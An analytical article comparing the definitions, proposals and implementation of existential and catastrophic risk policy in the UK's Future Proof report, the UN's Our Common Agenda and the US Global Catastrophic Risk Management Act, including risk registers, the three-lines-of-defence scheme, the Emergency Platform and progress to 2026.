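# Existential and extreme risk in government policy: Future Proof, Our Common Agenda and the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

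## What is an existential risk, and how did the idea reach governments?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, on wider definitions, of some other disaster from which humanity could never recover. Philosophers developed the idea, and it stayed mostly in universities until about 2020. It then appeared within nineteen months in three texts meant for governments. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, made recommendations to the British government. In *Our Common Agenda* (United Nations, 2021), UN Secretary-General António Guterres put proposals to the member states. The third text, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (GCRMA), is a law that the U.S. Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023. Its definitions are now in the U.S. Code's *Title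 6—Domestic Security*.

### Three texts, three definitions

Most of the field works from a definition by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom counted two outcomes as existential: the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Because the definition specifies "desirable" development, a species that survives for a million years in misery has still suffered an existential catastrophe. Toby Ord, a colleague at the institute, covered both outcomes with a single definition in *Existential risk* (2020), where existential risks are those that could destroy humanity's long-term potential. On this definition, extinction is only the most obvious way to lose that potential.

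Longtermism is a separate ethical view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Lynch (2022), in *DevExplains*, takes this definition from another Oxford philosopher, William MacAskill. Longtermists have a special reason to fear extinction because it would prevent all later generations from existing. But people can object to extinction without accepting longtermism, since extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time.

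The British report, *Future Proof*, uses "extreme risk" as an umbrella term for global catastrophic risks and existential risks. This usage comes from *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which Avin, Sundaram and colleagues submitted for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk after a House of Lords committee on risk planning asked witnesses what they understood the term to mean. Their answer defined existential risks in Bostrom's words. Ord and colleagues copied it almost verbatim and cited it in a footnote, but they replaced "earth-originating intelligent life" with "humanity" and dropped Bostrom's phrase about desirable development.

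Global catastrophic risks, in the same scheme, threaten "significant loss of life or value across the world" but leave room for recovery. As a rough guide to scale, Ord and colleagues mention disasters that kill 10% or more of the human population, which in 2021 meant nearly 800 million people. Their report presents Covid-19 as a foretaste of extreme risk, but the pandemic fell far below that threshold. *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates of about 20 million excess deaths from Covid, a fortieth of that number. Covid does pass a lower threshold from the literature, 10 million deaths, which Avin and colleagues had mentioned but the British report left out.

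In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. *Future Proof* repeats the figure beside its definitions without showing how he reached it. This is equivalent to a constant risk of about one in 550 a year. The figure is one philosopher's considered judgement, not an actuarial estimate, because there is no record of past existential catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency.

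Our Common Agenda, Guterres's report for the United Nations, does not define extreme, catastrophic or existential risks. It calls for work to "better define and identify" them, but adds that states cannot wait for agreed definitions before they act. This makes diplomatic sense, because 193 governments could argue over the wording for years, and most of the measures under consideration would be the same under any definition. But the lack of a definition also lets the meaning of "existential risk" shift. Elsewhere in the report, Guterres calls the ability to spread disinformation on a large scale an existential risk to humanity, which neither Bostrom's definition nor Ord's supports without a good deal of extra argument.

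Congress defined existential risk narrowly in the U.S. Code, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A global catastrophic risk is the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The combined term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", is broader than either of its parts because it includes threats that could cause the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure. U.S. law defines critical infrastructure by its importance to the United States, so a disaster confined to one country could apparently qualify.

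These definitions disagree about a world dictatorship that takes power with few deaths and keeps it for ever through very good surveillance. For Bostrom and Ord, this is clearly an existential catastrophe, because humanity loses its future even though it survives. The British definition should cover it too, but less clearly because it drops the word "desirable", so a regime that kept science and industry growing could claim to have preserved humanity's potential. The dictatorship would fall far short of the 10% death toll. It is impossible to say whether it counts under the UN's definition. Under the GCRMA, it is not an existential risk, even though it is permanent, because people are still alive. It could count as a global catastrophic risk, but that category also includes disasters from which the world might recover in a generation.

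The statute therefore leaves out permanence, the feature that led Bostrom and Ord to set these risks apart. There is a decent case for doing so. An official can say whether a scenario ends in extinction, but whether it destroys humanity's potential depends on what one thinks that potential is, and an emergency management agency is an odd body to decide that.

### From the universities to government

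The Future of Humanity Institute ran from 2005 to 2024 (Sandberg, 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). Its early research was largely about the ethics of human enhancement. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the gravest dangers to humanity were not yet an established academic subject when the institute's staff began to publish on them. The Cambridge centre, which the astronomer Martin Rees co-founded, focused entirely on extinction and the collapse of civilisation.

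The Centre for Long-Term Resilience supplied people who knew how government departments work, which these centres lacked. Angus Mercer, its co-founder and chief executive, is a lawyer who had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development and a speechwriter in its Secretary of State's office, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Sophie Dannreuther, its director, had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. Ord had advised the Cabinet Office and the Prime Minister's Office. The Cambridge centre's site lists eleven authors for Future Proof, and most of the others came from the two universities. One of them, Jess Whittlestone, had also signed the evidence to the Lords, which helps to explain why the same definitions appear in both. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who was by then a visiting researcher at the Cambridge centre,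 and Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, were among those who endorsed the report.

In Future Proof, published in June 2021, Ord and colleagues presented Covid as an opportunity to act. They compared public support for prevention to an immune response that would fade, and urged ministers to put lasting protections in place before it did. The government had already accepted, without using philosophical language, that rare and catastrophic events deserved planning. Its Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy, published that March, referred to "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats" and promised a national resilience strategy within the year. Ord and colleagues proposed ways to meet that commitment, with engineered pandemics and advanced AI as the top priorities.

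In the United States, Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 June 2022. Their committee, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, approved it by voice vote six weeks later. The committee's report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), relied on two sources to explain why the country needed the law. Most of its list of dangers came from the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body that publishes regular surveys of catastrophic risk. Its point that new technology can both create and reduce existential risks came from the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the US government. The committee cited neither Ord nor the British report. Edge, a website for essays by scientists, lists the National Intelligence Council among the bodies Ord has advised, but it gives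 no date or subject, so this is at most a hint of a connection.

The Swedish foundation comes closest to being a common source for the three documents. Future Proof cites its 2017 survey in a footnote beside its definitions, and the Senate committee cites the 2021 edition. The link to the UN is much weaker. A background paper for the Secretary-General's report thanks one of the foundation's staff.

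### A shared sentence

In June 2021, Ord and colleagues wrote in *Future Proof*, "We do not know which extreme risk event will come next". The United Nations report *Our Common Agenda*, dated 5 August 2021, has the same wording. Both then give "another pandemic" as the first possibility and later add "something completely different".

The shared wording is unlikely to be a coincidence, because "extreme risk event" is not a stock phrase of diplomacy and the British authors had used it more than once. Either one text drew on the other or both drew on something earlier, such as a briefing note. The dates favour a path from the British authors to the UN but do not prove one, since the UN's consultations had been going on since October 2020 and an adviser could have given the same lines to both. It is also unclear who passed the wording on. Ord or any of his co-authors might have supplied the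 sentence, or a UN official might have copied it from a published report without speaking to anyone. There is no footnote or shared author to go on here, as there is with the Cambridge evidence.

The two texts also use the sentence differently. Ord and colleagues go straight on to say that they do know what many of the worst risks are, and their specific proposals concentrate on two of them. Guterres argues nearly the opposite, that because no one knows which crisis is coming, preparations should be "agnostic" about its type. He also adds to the list a new war, a cyberattack, a nuclear event and an environmental disaster, most of which diplomats already worried about.

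A second echo is weaker. Ord and colleagues write that the cost of better preparation "pales in comparison" to the cost of Covid, and Guterres uses the same words to compare the cost of preparing for serious risks with the cost of failure. But the idiom is common, and Guterres uses it elsewhere in the report to say that Covid itself may pale beside what is to come. On its own, the shared wording would be little evidence of a link between the two texts.

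The two cost claims also differ in substance. The UN version has no figures. The British one compares programmes costing tens of millions of pounds with a loss of over £300 billion in 2020, which is the gap between the official deficit forecasts made in March (£55 billion) and November (£394 billion) of that year. That gap measures extra government borrowing, so it leaves out most of what the pandemic cost households and firms. More importantly, the claim includes no estimate of how much the preparation would achieve. If the measures cost £50 million a year, they pay for themselves by lowering the yearly chance of another loss on that scale by about one in 6,800. That is a small reduction, and the claim is probably right, but someone still has to argue that the measures would achieve it. Hale and colleagues, including Ord, later tried to make the argument with world figures. They cited projections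 that put Covid's lasting economic toll above $50 trillion, hundreds of times what the world had spent on pandemic preparedness in the previous decade. This comparison also uses the total damage rather than the damage that preparation would prevent.

### Ord and the UN

Ord's published comments show that he engaged with the UN on existential risk, but not that he worked on *Our Common Agenda*. When the UN's 2020 *Human Development Report* carried his seven-page piece on existential risk, he told the Future of Humanity Institute that it was "great to engage with the UN" on the subject. He said there had been plenty of engagement on single risks such as nuclear weapons, but less on existential risk as a whole.

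The best evidence of Ord's part in *Our Common Agenda* comes from other people. *Future Thinking and Future Generations* (Steven and Francuz, 2021), a background paper commissioned for the report, thanks him for his time and expertise. It also thanks members of the Secretary-General's team, including Volker Türk, who led the drafting, for discussions while the team was at work. Tildy Stokes, of the British parliamentary group for future generations, is thanked both there and in *Future Proof*, so at least two people, Ord and Stokes, had ties to both papers. The United Nations' *Acknowledgments and selected references* lists the background paper among written contributions and Ord's book, *The Precipice*, under other sources. It does not list *Future Proof*, though it describes itself as incomplete. This evidence establishes that Ord advised and that UN staff drew on his book, but not that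 he helped draft the report.

The report's concern for future generations goes back to the UN Charter, which opens with a promise to save "succeeding generations" from war. Steven and Francuz trace it through the Stockholm environment conference of 1972 to a 2013 proposal for a High Commissioner for Future Generations. UN officials cited the UN's own history to Lynch in late 2022, just after prosecutors had charged Sam Bankman-Fried with fraud. Bankman-Fried was a wealthy backer of effective altruism, a movement in which Ord and MacAskill are leading figures. The officials said that the UN had been defending people of the future long before that movement. One pointed out that the Futures Lab, a forecasting unit that Guterres had proposed, would plan five to ten years ahead, not thousands.

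## What did the three documents ask for?

### Gaps in Britain's risk assessment

*Future Proof*, by Ord and colleagues, lists tasks for British ministers to start within twelve months. Many concern particular technologies, but the largest proposed change to how government works responds to a weakness they saw in the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's classified assessment of the main risks to the country. They thought Britain was fairly good at identifying risks by international standards, but that the NSRA tended to leave out low-probability risks and future ones, two categories that cover most of the extreme risks.

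Future Proof's main example comes from the National Risk Register, the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment. The register's estimate was that a new infectious disease other than influenza could cause up to 100 deaths. By June 2021, Covid had killed more than 100,000 people in Britain. The government had a plan for pandemic influenza, but the plan made no provision for a lockdown.

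The example doesn't quite fit the complaint, because a flu pandemic had been at the top of British lists of concerns since swine flu in 2009. Officials had prepared for the wrong virus rather than dismissed pandemics as too unlikely. *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (Ord 2021), a working paper behind the British report, gives a better example. The government added volcanic ash to its risk assessment only in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland in 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s had long suggested that such an event was likely. Planning for a risk only after it has happened once is tolerable for ash clouds but can't work for extinction.

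Ord and colleagues also found that the NSRA described risks through a "reasonable worst-case scenario" without clearly defining the term. A minister might therefore mistake the worst case that officials thought it reasonable to plan for for the worst that could happen. They also found that nobody in the centre of government was responsible for checking the quality of departments' plans.

### Three lines of defence

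Future Proof proposed that government adopt the three lines of defence, a structure that banks and other companies use to divide risk management among those responsible for a risk, those who oversee them and an independent auditor. One risk it would cover is a long failure of the electricity grid, which Ord and colleagues expected to spoil food and medicine and cut off communications, fuel and water. In the worst case, nuclear reactors would melt down.

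The first line is a Risk Ownership Unit, a team of two to six civil servants inside the department that already deals with the risk. Ord proposed eight. The grid unit would sit in the business and energy department or the Cabinet Office and cover severe weather, solar storms, electromagnetic pulses (bursts of energy that can wreck electronics) and hacking. Its first project would be to fully evaluate what the grid needs, such as small local networks that can keep running through a long blackout. The minister would remain answerable for the risk.

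*Three lines of defence*, Ord's written evidence to the House of Lords, put the cost of the grid unit at £182,000 a year. That pays for a head and a second official who would deal with the rest of the department and the overseers in the second line. Two people can commission an evaluation and chase the results, but someone else would have to do the engineering.

The second line is a Chief Risk Officer with an Office of Risk Management. The officer would decide which minister is responsible for the grid risk and then check the unit's plan. This would include a vulnerability assessment of how strong the existing protections are and how quickly the threat would arrive. A solar storm can reach Earth in about a day, so the officer should send back a plan that needs a week's notice.

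The third line is a National Extreme Risks Institute, outside government and accountable to Parliament. It would have 13 staff, some with security clearance, and ideally an endowment so that ministers couldn't withhold its funding. It would make its own assessment of grid failure and then "red-team" the department, looking for holes in its plan as an opponent would. Its recommendations would go to the Chief Risk Officer, who would have to implement them.

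An Oversight Committee would connect the three lines, and the Chief Risk Officer would report to its chair as well as to a senior civil servant. Ord and colleagues suggested that either a parliamentarian or the head of the institute could chair the committee. The second option seems a mistake, because the institute's head would then supervise the officer, and the institute would audit work for which its own head was partly responsible.

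Ord and colleagues also raised the objection that their own scheme could create a silo. Once extreme risks have their own units, officer and institute, other officials may decide that these risks are somebody else's business. They replied that Whitehall lacks accountability more than coordination. With no single person responsible for risk management, it loses out to the "tyranny of the urgent", and without the other lines nobody makes the owners of a risk act on it. They also wanted the units to belong fully to their departments, which would help prevent a silo.

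The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the Chief Risk Officer having real power. The officer is supposed to hold ministers to account, but British ministers answer to Parliament and the Prime Minister, not to officials. Ord saw this difficulty and asked for someone very senior with vocal backing from the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service. In the version he sent to the Lords, the job went to a new Deputy National Security Adviser, who would also have taken charge of the NSRA. That post would at least have had a place in an existing hierarchy. As a lighter option, Ord and colleagues suggested giving the third line to the National Audit Office, which already audits government spending but lacks expertise in extreme risks.

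### Artificial intelligence and biosecurity

Most of the specific requests concern AI and biosecurity. Ord and colleagues chose these two because climate change and nuclear weapons already received far more attention. Ord also considered them more likely to cause an existential catastrophe. He put the chance over the next hundred years at one in 10 from AI that does not share human aims and one in 30 from engineered pandemics, compared with one in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change and one in 10,000 from natural pandemics. He called these rough personal estimates.

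Ord and colleagues divided the risks from AI into three kinds. Misuse is deliberate harm, such as using fake video to disrupt politics. Accidents happen when a system does something nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Structural risks come from what widespread AI does to society even if no one misuses it and nothing malfunctions. It might put many people out of work quickly, for example, or concentrate power in a few companies and states. None of these examples is close to an extreme risk as they define it. The case for treating AI as an extreme risk depends on much more capable systems. They wrote separately that human-level AI with the wrong objectives would be an extreme risk, and cited a survey of scientists whose median guess for when human-level AI would arrive was 2040.

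On AI, Future Proof recommended that the British government track progress in the field itself and bring in technical experts through a scheme like TechCongress, which places technologists in the US Congress. It called for Britain to promise to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons and to press other countries to do the same. It also called for the Ministry of Defence to drop its definition of an autonomous weapon, which required something close to human intelligence and so excluded every weapon in development anywhere. The most expensive request was a pool of computing power, free for research on AI safety and for socially useful applications, because universities could not match the budgets behind recent advances.

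On biosecurity, Future Proof asked for one body to take responsibility for all biological threats, including laboratory leaks and weapons. It also wanted companies that make DNA to order to screen every order for dangerous pathogens, and called for regulation if they did not do so voluntarily. It proposed a £3 million prize for the first group to build a usable tool for clinical metagenomics, which sequences all the DNA in a patient's sample and looks for the closest matches in a database of known pathogens, at roughly £100 a sample. Future Proof argued that this would have shown at once that Covid was caused by a new virus whose nearest match was SARS.

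The summary table in Future Proof prices nine continuing measures:

| Request | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power for AI safety and socially useful AI | £35 million |
| Three lines of defence and NSRA reform | £8.3 million |
| Defence Software Safety Authority, to regulate military AI | £5 million |
| AI experts in government | £1.5 million |
| One body for all biological threats | £1 million |
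| Biosecurity Leadership Council and liaison officer | £1 million |
| Government red team | £800,000 |
| Tracking of AI progress | £600,000 |
| Stress-testing of computer and AI systems | £200,000 |
| **Total** | **£53.4 million** |

The prize adds a one-off £3 million. Nearly two thirds of the annual total is for computing power, so the whole reform of risk management is cheap even by the standards of this list. The total may count some money twice. About half of the £8.3 million is a fund for the Chief Risk Officer's first changes, and Ord based its size on costed recommendations from experts in AI, biosecurity and other fields. Several items elsewhere in the table look like the same recommendations, so removing any double counting would cut the total by at most about £4 million.

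The requests without a price matter more. They include extra research on AI safety and biosecurity, an evaluation of the grid, and an international commitment to spend a fixed share of GDP on extreme risks, like NATO's 2% for defence. In 2021, 0.1% of British GDP was more than £2 billion, about forty times the total in the table. Future Proof's claim that tens of millions of pounds would achieve a great deal is fair, but it doesn't apply to everything the paper asked for.

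Future Proof asked the Treasury to change how it values the future, but gave no cost for this proposal. The Treasury's guidance on appraising projects, the Green Book, discounts later costs and benefits at 3.5% a year, so a benefit of £1 million thirty years away counts as about £356,000 today. Future Proof proposed removing the part of the rate that reflects a pure preference for having things sooner, and making the rest fall faster over time. It also proposed that the Green Book state that its formula fails for major disasters, which could leave later generations poorer.

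### The UN proposals

In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres also asked for decisions that value the future instead of discounting it, but he proposed institutions rather than changes to economic formulas. The first group of institutions was for future generations, by which the United Nations mainly meant the 10.9 billion people due to be born by the end of the century.

The Futures Lab would bring together the UN's work on forecasting. It would assess how major policies might affect the future, report on long-term trends and catastrophic risks, and help governments do the same. A Special Envoy for Future Generations would represent people born over the coming century, inside the UN and in dealings with states. One of the envoy's first tasks would be to explore a new use for the Trusteeship Council, possibly as a forum for representing later generations. The council, a UN body that once supervised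 territories on their way to self-government, has been inactive since 1994. States would also adopt a Declaration on Future Generations. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, already had one, but Guterres wanted the new text to spell out duties and set up a way of monitoring how well governments deal with long-term problems.

The second group dealt with major risks. Every five years, the UN would give member states a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report, using work from the Futures Lab and outside experts. The more ambitious proposal was an Emergency Platform for complex global crises. It would be a set of arrangements agreed in advance, not a new standing body, and would bring together governments, international banks, companies, scientists and others once a crisis had begun. The arrangements would cover who takes part, who pays and when the platform shuts down, and regular exercises would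 test them.

Guterres wrote that the platform would be "triggered automatically" by any crisis of sufficient scale. But he left the threshold to later terms of reference, and the platform could not be triggered automatically without one. In a 2023 United Nations policy brief, *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks*, he proposed that the Secretary-General decide whether to trigger it, based on a crisis's severity, reach and complexity, after consulting the president of the General Assembly and others. He kept the word "automatically" in the brief, where it seems to mean only that states would not have to vote each time.

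The platform was meant to cover any type of crisis, partly because no one knew which would come next and partly because the world's existing arrangements are mostly for single sectors. The World Health Organization can declare a health emergency, but in 2021 there was no agreed way to convene everyone who would matter in a global economic crash. Covid had been a health crisis and an economic crisis at once. One set of rules for all emergencies would fill such gaps without a separate negotiation for each. However, general rules can settle who comes to the meeting, but they can't produce a vaccine or repair a power grid.

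A platform that starts work after a crisis begins is also of limited use against existential risk. It might help in the first weeks of an engineered pandemic, while there is still time to contain it. But recovery from an existential catastrophe is impossible by definition, so most of the useful work has to happen beforehand. In this part of the report, that work falls mainly to the five-yearly risk report, which would warn governments but could not make them act.

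Guterres gave no cost estimates for these proposals. He planned to take the platform and the declaration to a Summit of the Future, which he hoped to hold in September 2023.

### The American law

The GCRMA is narrower than the other two texts, but it has the force of law. Congress set out five duties.

The first is an assessment of global catastrophic risk. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinate it with senior officials from sixteen other departments, agencies and offices, including the Treasury and NASA.

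The second is a report to committees of Congress, due within a year of 23 December 2022 and every ten years after that. Each report must contain expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next thirty years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. For comparison, Ord's estimate of one in six per century is about one in 19 over thirty years if the risk is constant. The report must also list possible threats, including very unlikely ones, which is almost exactly what Ord and colleagues thought the NSRA lacked. It must forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years, and explain what stops the Secretary from assessing it better.

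Third, the Secretary must add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, the documents that set out how federal agencies work together in a disaster. The annex contains a strategy for meeting the basic needs of American civilians after a catastrophe, including food, water, shelter, health care and public safety. Congress told the planners to assume the following:

- The disaster has destroyed or shut down several levels of critical infrastructure, possibly including transport, communications, energy, health care and water.
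- State, local and tribal governments are victims too, and may barely function.
- The emergency is more than those governments can handle under existing disaster law.
- The armed forces are fighting a war or a cyber conflict, or can't give much help for some other reason.

Ordinary disaster plans, such as those for hurricanes, rely on undamaged places to help damaged ones, with the military in reserve. These assumptions remove most of that help and leave planners with only federal civilian agencies, charities, companies, foreign allies and the survivors themselves, which is why the strategy must also promote "non-reliance on government relief" and seek agreements with allies.

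The fourth duty is to test the strategy in an exercise, which FEMA must lead within a year of the annex's completion. The fifth is to report to Congress on the strategy and how the test went, within a year of the exercise. The Secretary must also recommend steps to improve readiness and any new legal powers that agencies need.

The annex has no deadline. The deadline for the exercise is counted from the annex, and the deadline for the final report is counted from the exercise, so a department that never finishes the annex never misses the later deadlines. The bill that Senators Portman and Peters introduced in June 2022 gave the strategy a one-year deadline. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs removed it that August by adopting a substitute text from Portman and Senator Alex Padilla. The substitute did improve the bill by requiring a risk report every ten years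 instead of just one.

The bill changed further before it became law. The committee's version gave the work to the President, who would have had ninety days to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk, co-chaired by a senior representative of the President and a deputy head of FEMA. Within six months of the risk report, the President would also have had to produce a second report on continuity of government, the plans that keep essential federal functions going through a disaster. It would have examined whether those plans could survive a global catastrophe and proposed a budget for fixing them. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs published its explanation of this version on 13 December 2022. Ten days later, the defence authorisation act became law with a GCRMA that included neither the interagency committee nor the continuity report.

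The enacted text leaves the Director of National Intelligence and the chair of the Federal Reserve off the committee, though the Senate bill had included them. It also drops a review of intelligence and early-warning systems and the requirements to make the strategy public and the risk report unclassified. The forecast of whether risk will rise or fall covers ten years instead of thirty, although the estimates of the risk itself still cover thirty.

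The most important change was probably moving the work from the President to the Secretary of Homeland Security. A president can give orders to every department on the list, but the Secretary can't, and Congress added that the Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. If the assessment found that the grid was likely to fail in a solar storm, the Secretary could tell Congress and plan for feeding people afterwards, but the Act would give the Secretary no power to make anyone protect the grid.

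The Act requires agencies to estimate the risk of a catastrophe and to look after Americans once one has struck, but not to make one less likely. Peters had described the bill in much the same way in *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, a press release from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. He said that it would help people in Michigan and elsewhere get what they needed from the federal government.

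## What have governments carried out?

By late 2026, none of the three governments and bodies had created the most powerful office or mechanism proposed to it. They had done more to assess risks than to give anyone new authority over them.

### The post Britain did not create

The proposal for a Chief Risk Officer came up again six months after Future Proof, in *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, which the House of Lords committee on risk planning published on 3 December 2021. Ord had sent the committee his scheme, as had many others with their own evidence. *Government responds to Select Committee report considering risk assessment and risk planning* (2022), from the Cambridge engineering centre CSIC, counts 99 written submissions and 85 witnesses.

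The peers asked for an Office for Preparedness and Resilience outside the departments, headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would both set standards for departments and audit their preparedness. The peers kept Ord's proposals for a chief risk officer and for independence from departments, but dropped his separation between overseers and auditors.

In the UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers promised only "further consideration" of the proposed office and chief risk officer. They worried that a new post might make the people who manage risks less accountable for them. Senior officials were blunter before the Public Accounts Committee, according to Civil Service World's *Perm secs push back at proposals for government chief risk officer*. Alex Chisholm, the civil service's chief operating officer, thought heads of departments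 might shift responsibility to such an officer, and Chris Wormald doubted that any one person could do the job. Meg Hillier, who chaired the committee, spoke of "real institutional resistance" and pointed out that the government already had a chief medical officer.

The buck-passing objection is serious, but the existing system has the same weakness. Civil Service World's *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role* reports MPs' complaint that nobody in government was responsible for forming an overall view of risks that cut across departments. A department can already assume that somebody else is handling those risks.

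Ministers created a Head of Resilience, which the UK Government (2022) announced in its Resilience Framework that December. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which published Future Proof, objected that the framework mentioned neither a Chief Risk Officer nor the three lines of defence. It was still asking for both after the government's 2023 update. A witness later told a UK parliamentary committee that neither the officer post nor an independent resilience institute had been created. In its latest progress report, which runs to June 2026, the UK Government (2026) describes a structure in which departments still own risks and the Cabinet Office leads overall. The report also mentions five new Chief Resilience Officers, but these are local posts.

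One earlier reform did fit Ord's diagnosis that urgent business crowds out preparation. In September 2022 the Cabinet Office split its resilience staff into a Resilience Directorate to reduce risks and a COBR Unit to handle crises (COBR is the government's emergency committee). The UK Government (2023) said the split had given both tasks more stability and capacity. In 2025 it merged the two units again into a COBR Directorate, which over the following year supported the response to storms, a terrorist attack on a Manchester synagogue, an outbreak of meningitis and a war in the Middle East. Staff who do both jobs may plan better because they know what crises are like, but combining the jobs is also how long-term work gets postponed.

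### Panels in place of an institute

The Covid-19 Inquiry revived the proposal for an independent body. In July 2024 its chair, Heather Hallett, called a statutory body for emergency preparedness the "most important" of her ten recommendations (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). In January 2025 the UK Government accepted that independent assessment was essential but put off deciding how to get it. By July it had decided that it did not need a new statutory body (UK Government, 2025).

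The UK government chose panels of experts instead. Each panel, chaired by someone from outside government, will take one risk that could disrupt the whole country, read the plans for it and interview the officials responsible. The government has promised to publish the conclusions and its response, subject to security. The panels will provide real outside scrutiny, similar to the red-teaming that Ord wanted from his institute. But the Cabinet Office instructs its own training body, the UK Resilience Academy, to convene them, and they report to the departments they examine, whereas Ord's institute would have answered to Parliament.

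The panels have also started slowly. They were due to begin work in April 2026. The Cabinet Office ran a pilot in December 2025, but in its progress report for the year to June 2026 it described the launch of the full programme as still to come.

Ministers have credited most of these changes to sources other than Future Proof. Their 2022 reply to the Lords did not mention it, and instead named the National Audit Office, two reviews of government and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The reply also said that officials had identified many of the improvements separately. The panels were a response to the Covid Inquiry. The best documented link to the academic field is a remark by Baroness Neville-Rolfe, a Cabinet Office minister, in Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). She said that Lord Rees, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, had "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered"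 the Lords report. Ministers never took up that report's recommendation for a Chief Risk Officer.

### How far ahead Britain looks

The NSRA has changed more than the offices around it. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from Cambridge's CSER, noted the Lords committee's finding that the NSRA neglected slow risks and those unlikely to happen within two years. The committee wanted a five-year horizon, plus a fifteen-year assessment for unlikely risks, chronic risks and the most significant ones.

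Ministers agreed to look up to five years ahead where they could. For malicious risks, such as terrorism, they said the uncertainty became unacceptable after two years. The UK Government's 2026 report confirms that the NSRA covers the next two to five years. A short horizon makes any steady risk look small. For example, Ord's estimate of one in six per century is equivalent to about one in 110 over five years.

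In July 2025 the government published a separate list of longer-term dangers, its first public analysis of chronic risks. It covers 26 risks under seven themes, including biosecurity and technology. These risks, such as antimicrobial resistance, climate change and organised crime, weaken a country gradually. An engineered pandemic in 2040 would be sudden and is probably unlikely in any given year, so it fits neither list well. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had made a similar complaint about the government's 2023 security review, which dropped the 2021 review's phrase about low-probability, catastrophic-impact events.

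The government has done better on two of Future Proof's narrower criticisms. It now describes the reasonable worst-case scenario as the worst plausible form of a risk. Its pandemic planning, which had assumed influenza, now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. The government is also reviewing the NSRA's method, and changes due from 2027 may include several scenarios for each risk. In 2026 it set up its first dedicated red team, to challenge an internal assessment of 23 emergency capabilities.

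Ord used a long failure of the electricity grid to explain the three lines of defence. In that case, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore power, other departments would deal with their own sectors, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate. The UK Government says that the Cabinet Office now co-leads on every such risk and has written an internal plan for each. This gives the centre a stronger leadership role than it had in 2021. But the new arrangements leave out effective checking, the main job of Ord's second line, because the Cabinet Office is poorly placed to check a plan it co-leads.

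### British work on biosecurity and AI

Britain published a new Biological Security Strategy in June 2023. It aims to make the country resilient by 2030 to biological threats of any origin, including engineered pathogens. A lead minister reports on it to Parliament every year. Future Proof had asked for one body to be responsible for all biological threats, and this partly meets that request. The government says it has made progress on all 15 of the strategy's outcomes and is on course to meet its 2028 commitments.

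The Integrated Review, published three months before Future Proof, had already committed the government to refreshing the strategy, and Covid had given ministers reason enough to do so. The autumn 2024 budget put £460 million into pandemic preparedness and health protection, according to the UK Government. That is nearly nine times the yearly total for all the proposals Future Proof costed, though most of the money has little to do with extinction. In autumn 2025 the government ran Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history.

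In its first national AI strategy, the British government said that it "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence [...] seriously", a line that CSER welcomed. In 2023 Britain founded the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models. The institute is the closest match to Future Proof's requests for the government to track AI progress itself and hire technical experts, although the resemblance alone doesn't prove that the report led to its creation. Loss of control over AI has featured less in general emergency planning. The 2026 resilience report discusses AI's effects on jobs and social trust, along with cyberattacks and deepfakes.

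### The UN's Emergency Platform

Guterres hoped that states would approve the Emergency Platform in the Pact for the Future, an agreement for the Summit of the Future in September 2024. *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Hoffman, 2024) records that by the last month of negotiations, "the Emergency Platform" had become "emergency platforms" in the drafts. Hoffman names three events as models for the kind of crisis a platform would cover: the 2008 financial crash, Covid, and the food shortages that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The war in Sudan might not qualify, even with 25 million people in need, because its effects are more confined to one region.

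Hoffman reported that most states liked the idea and predicted that they would agree on some kind of coordination mechanism. In the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, however, they committed only to "Consider approaches to strengthen the United Nations system response to complex global shocks". The commitment doesn't mention a platform or a trigger. The UN must also stay within its existing authorities, consult member states and avoid duplicating the work of its own agencies.

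On 19 September, three days before the summit proper, Pakistan objected to five provisions on behalf of the Like-Minded Group, which includes China, Cuba, Russia and Venezuela. *UNGA 79 special edition* (Lynch, 2024) reports that one of the five was the provision to consider strengthening the UN's role in global shocks. It does not give the group's reasons, but the conditions in the final text suggest what they may have been. The 2023 version would have let the Secretary-General trigger the platform without a vote of member states, which a government wary of outside interference could easily see as a new emergency power.

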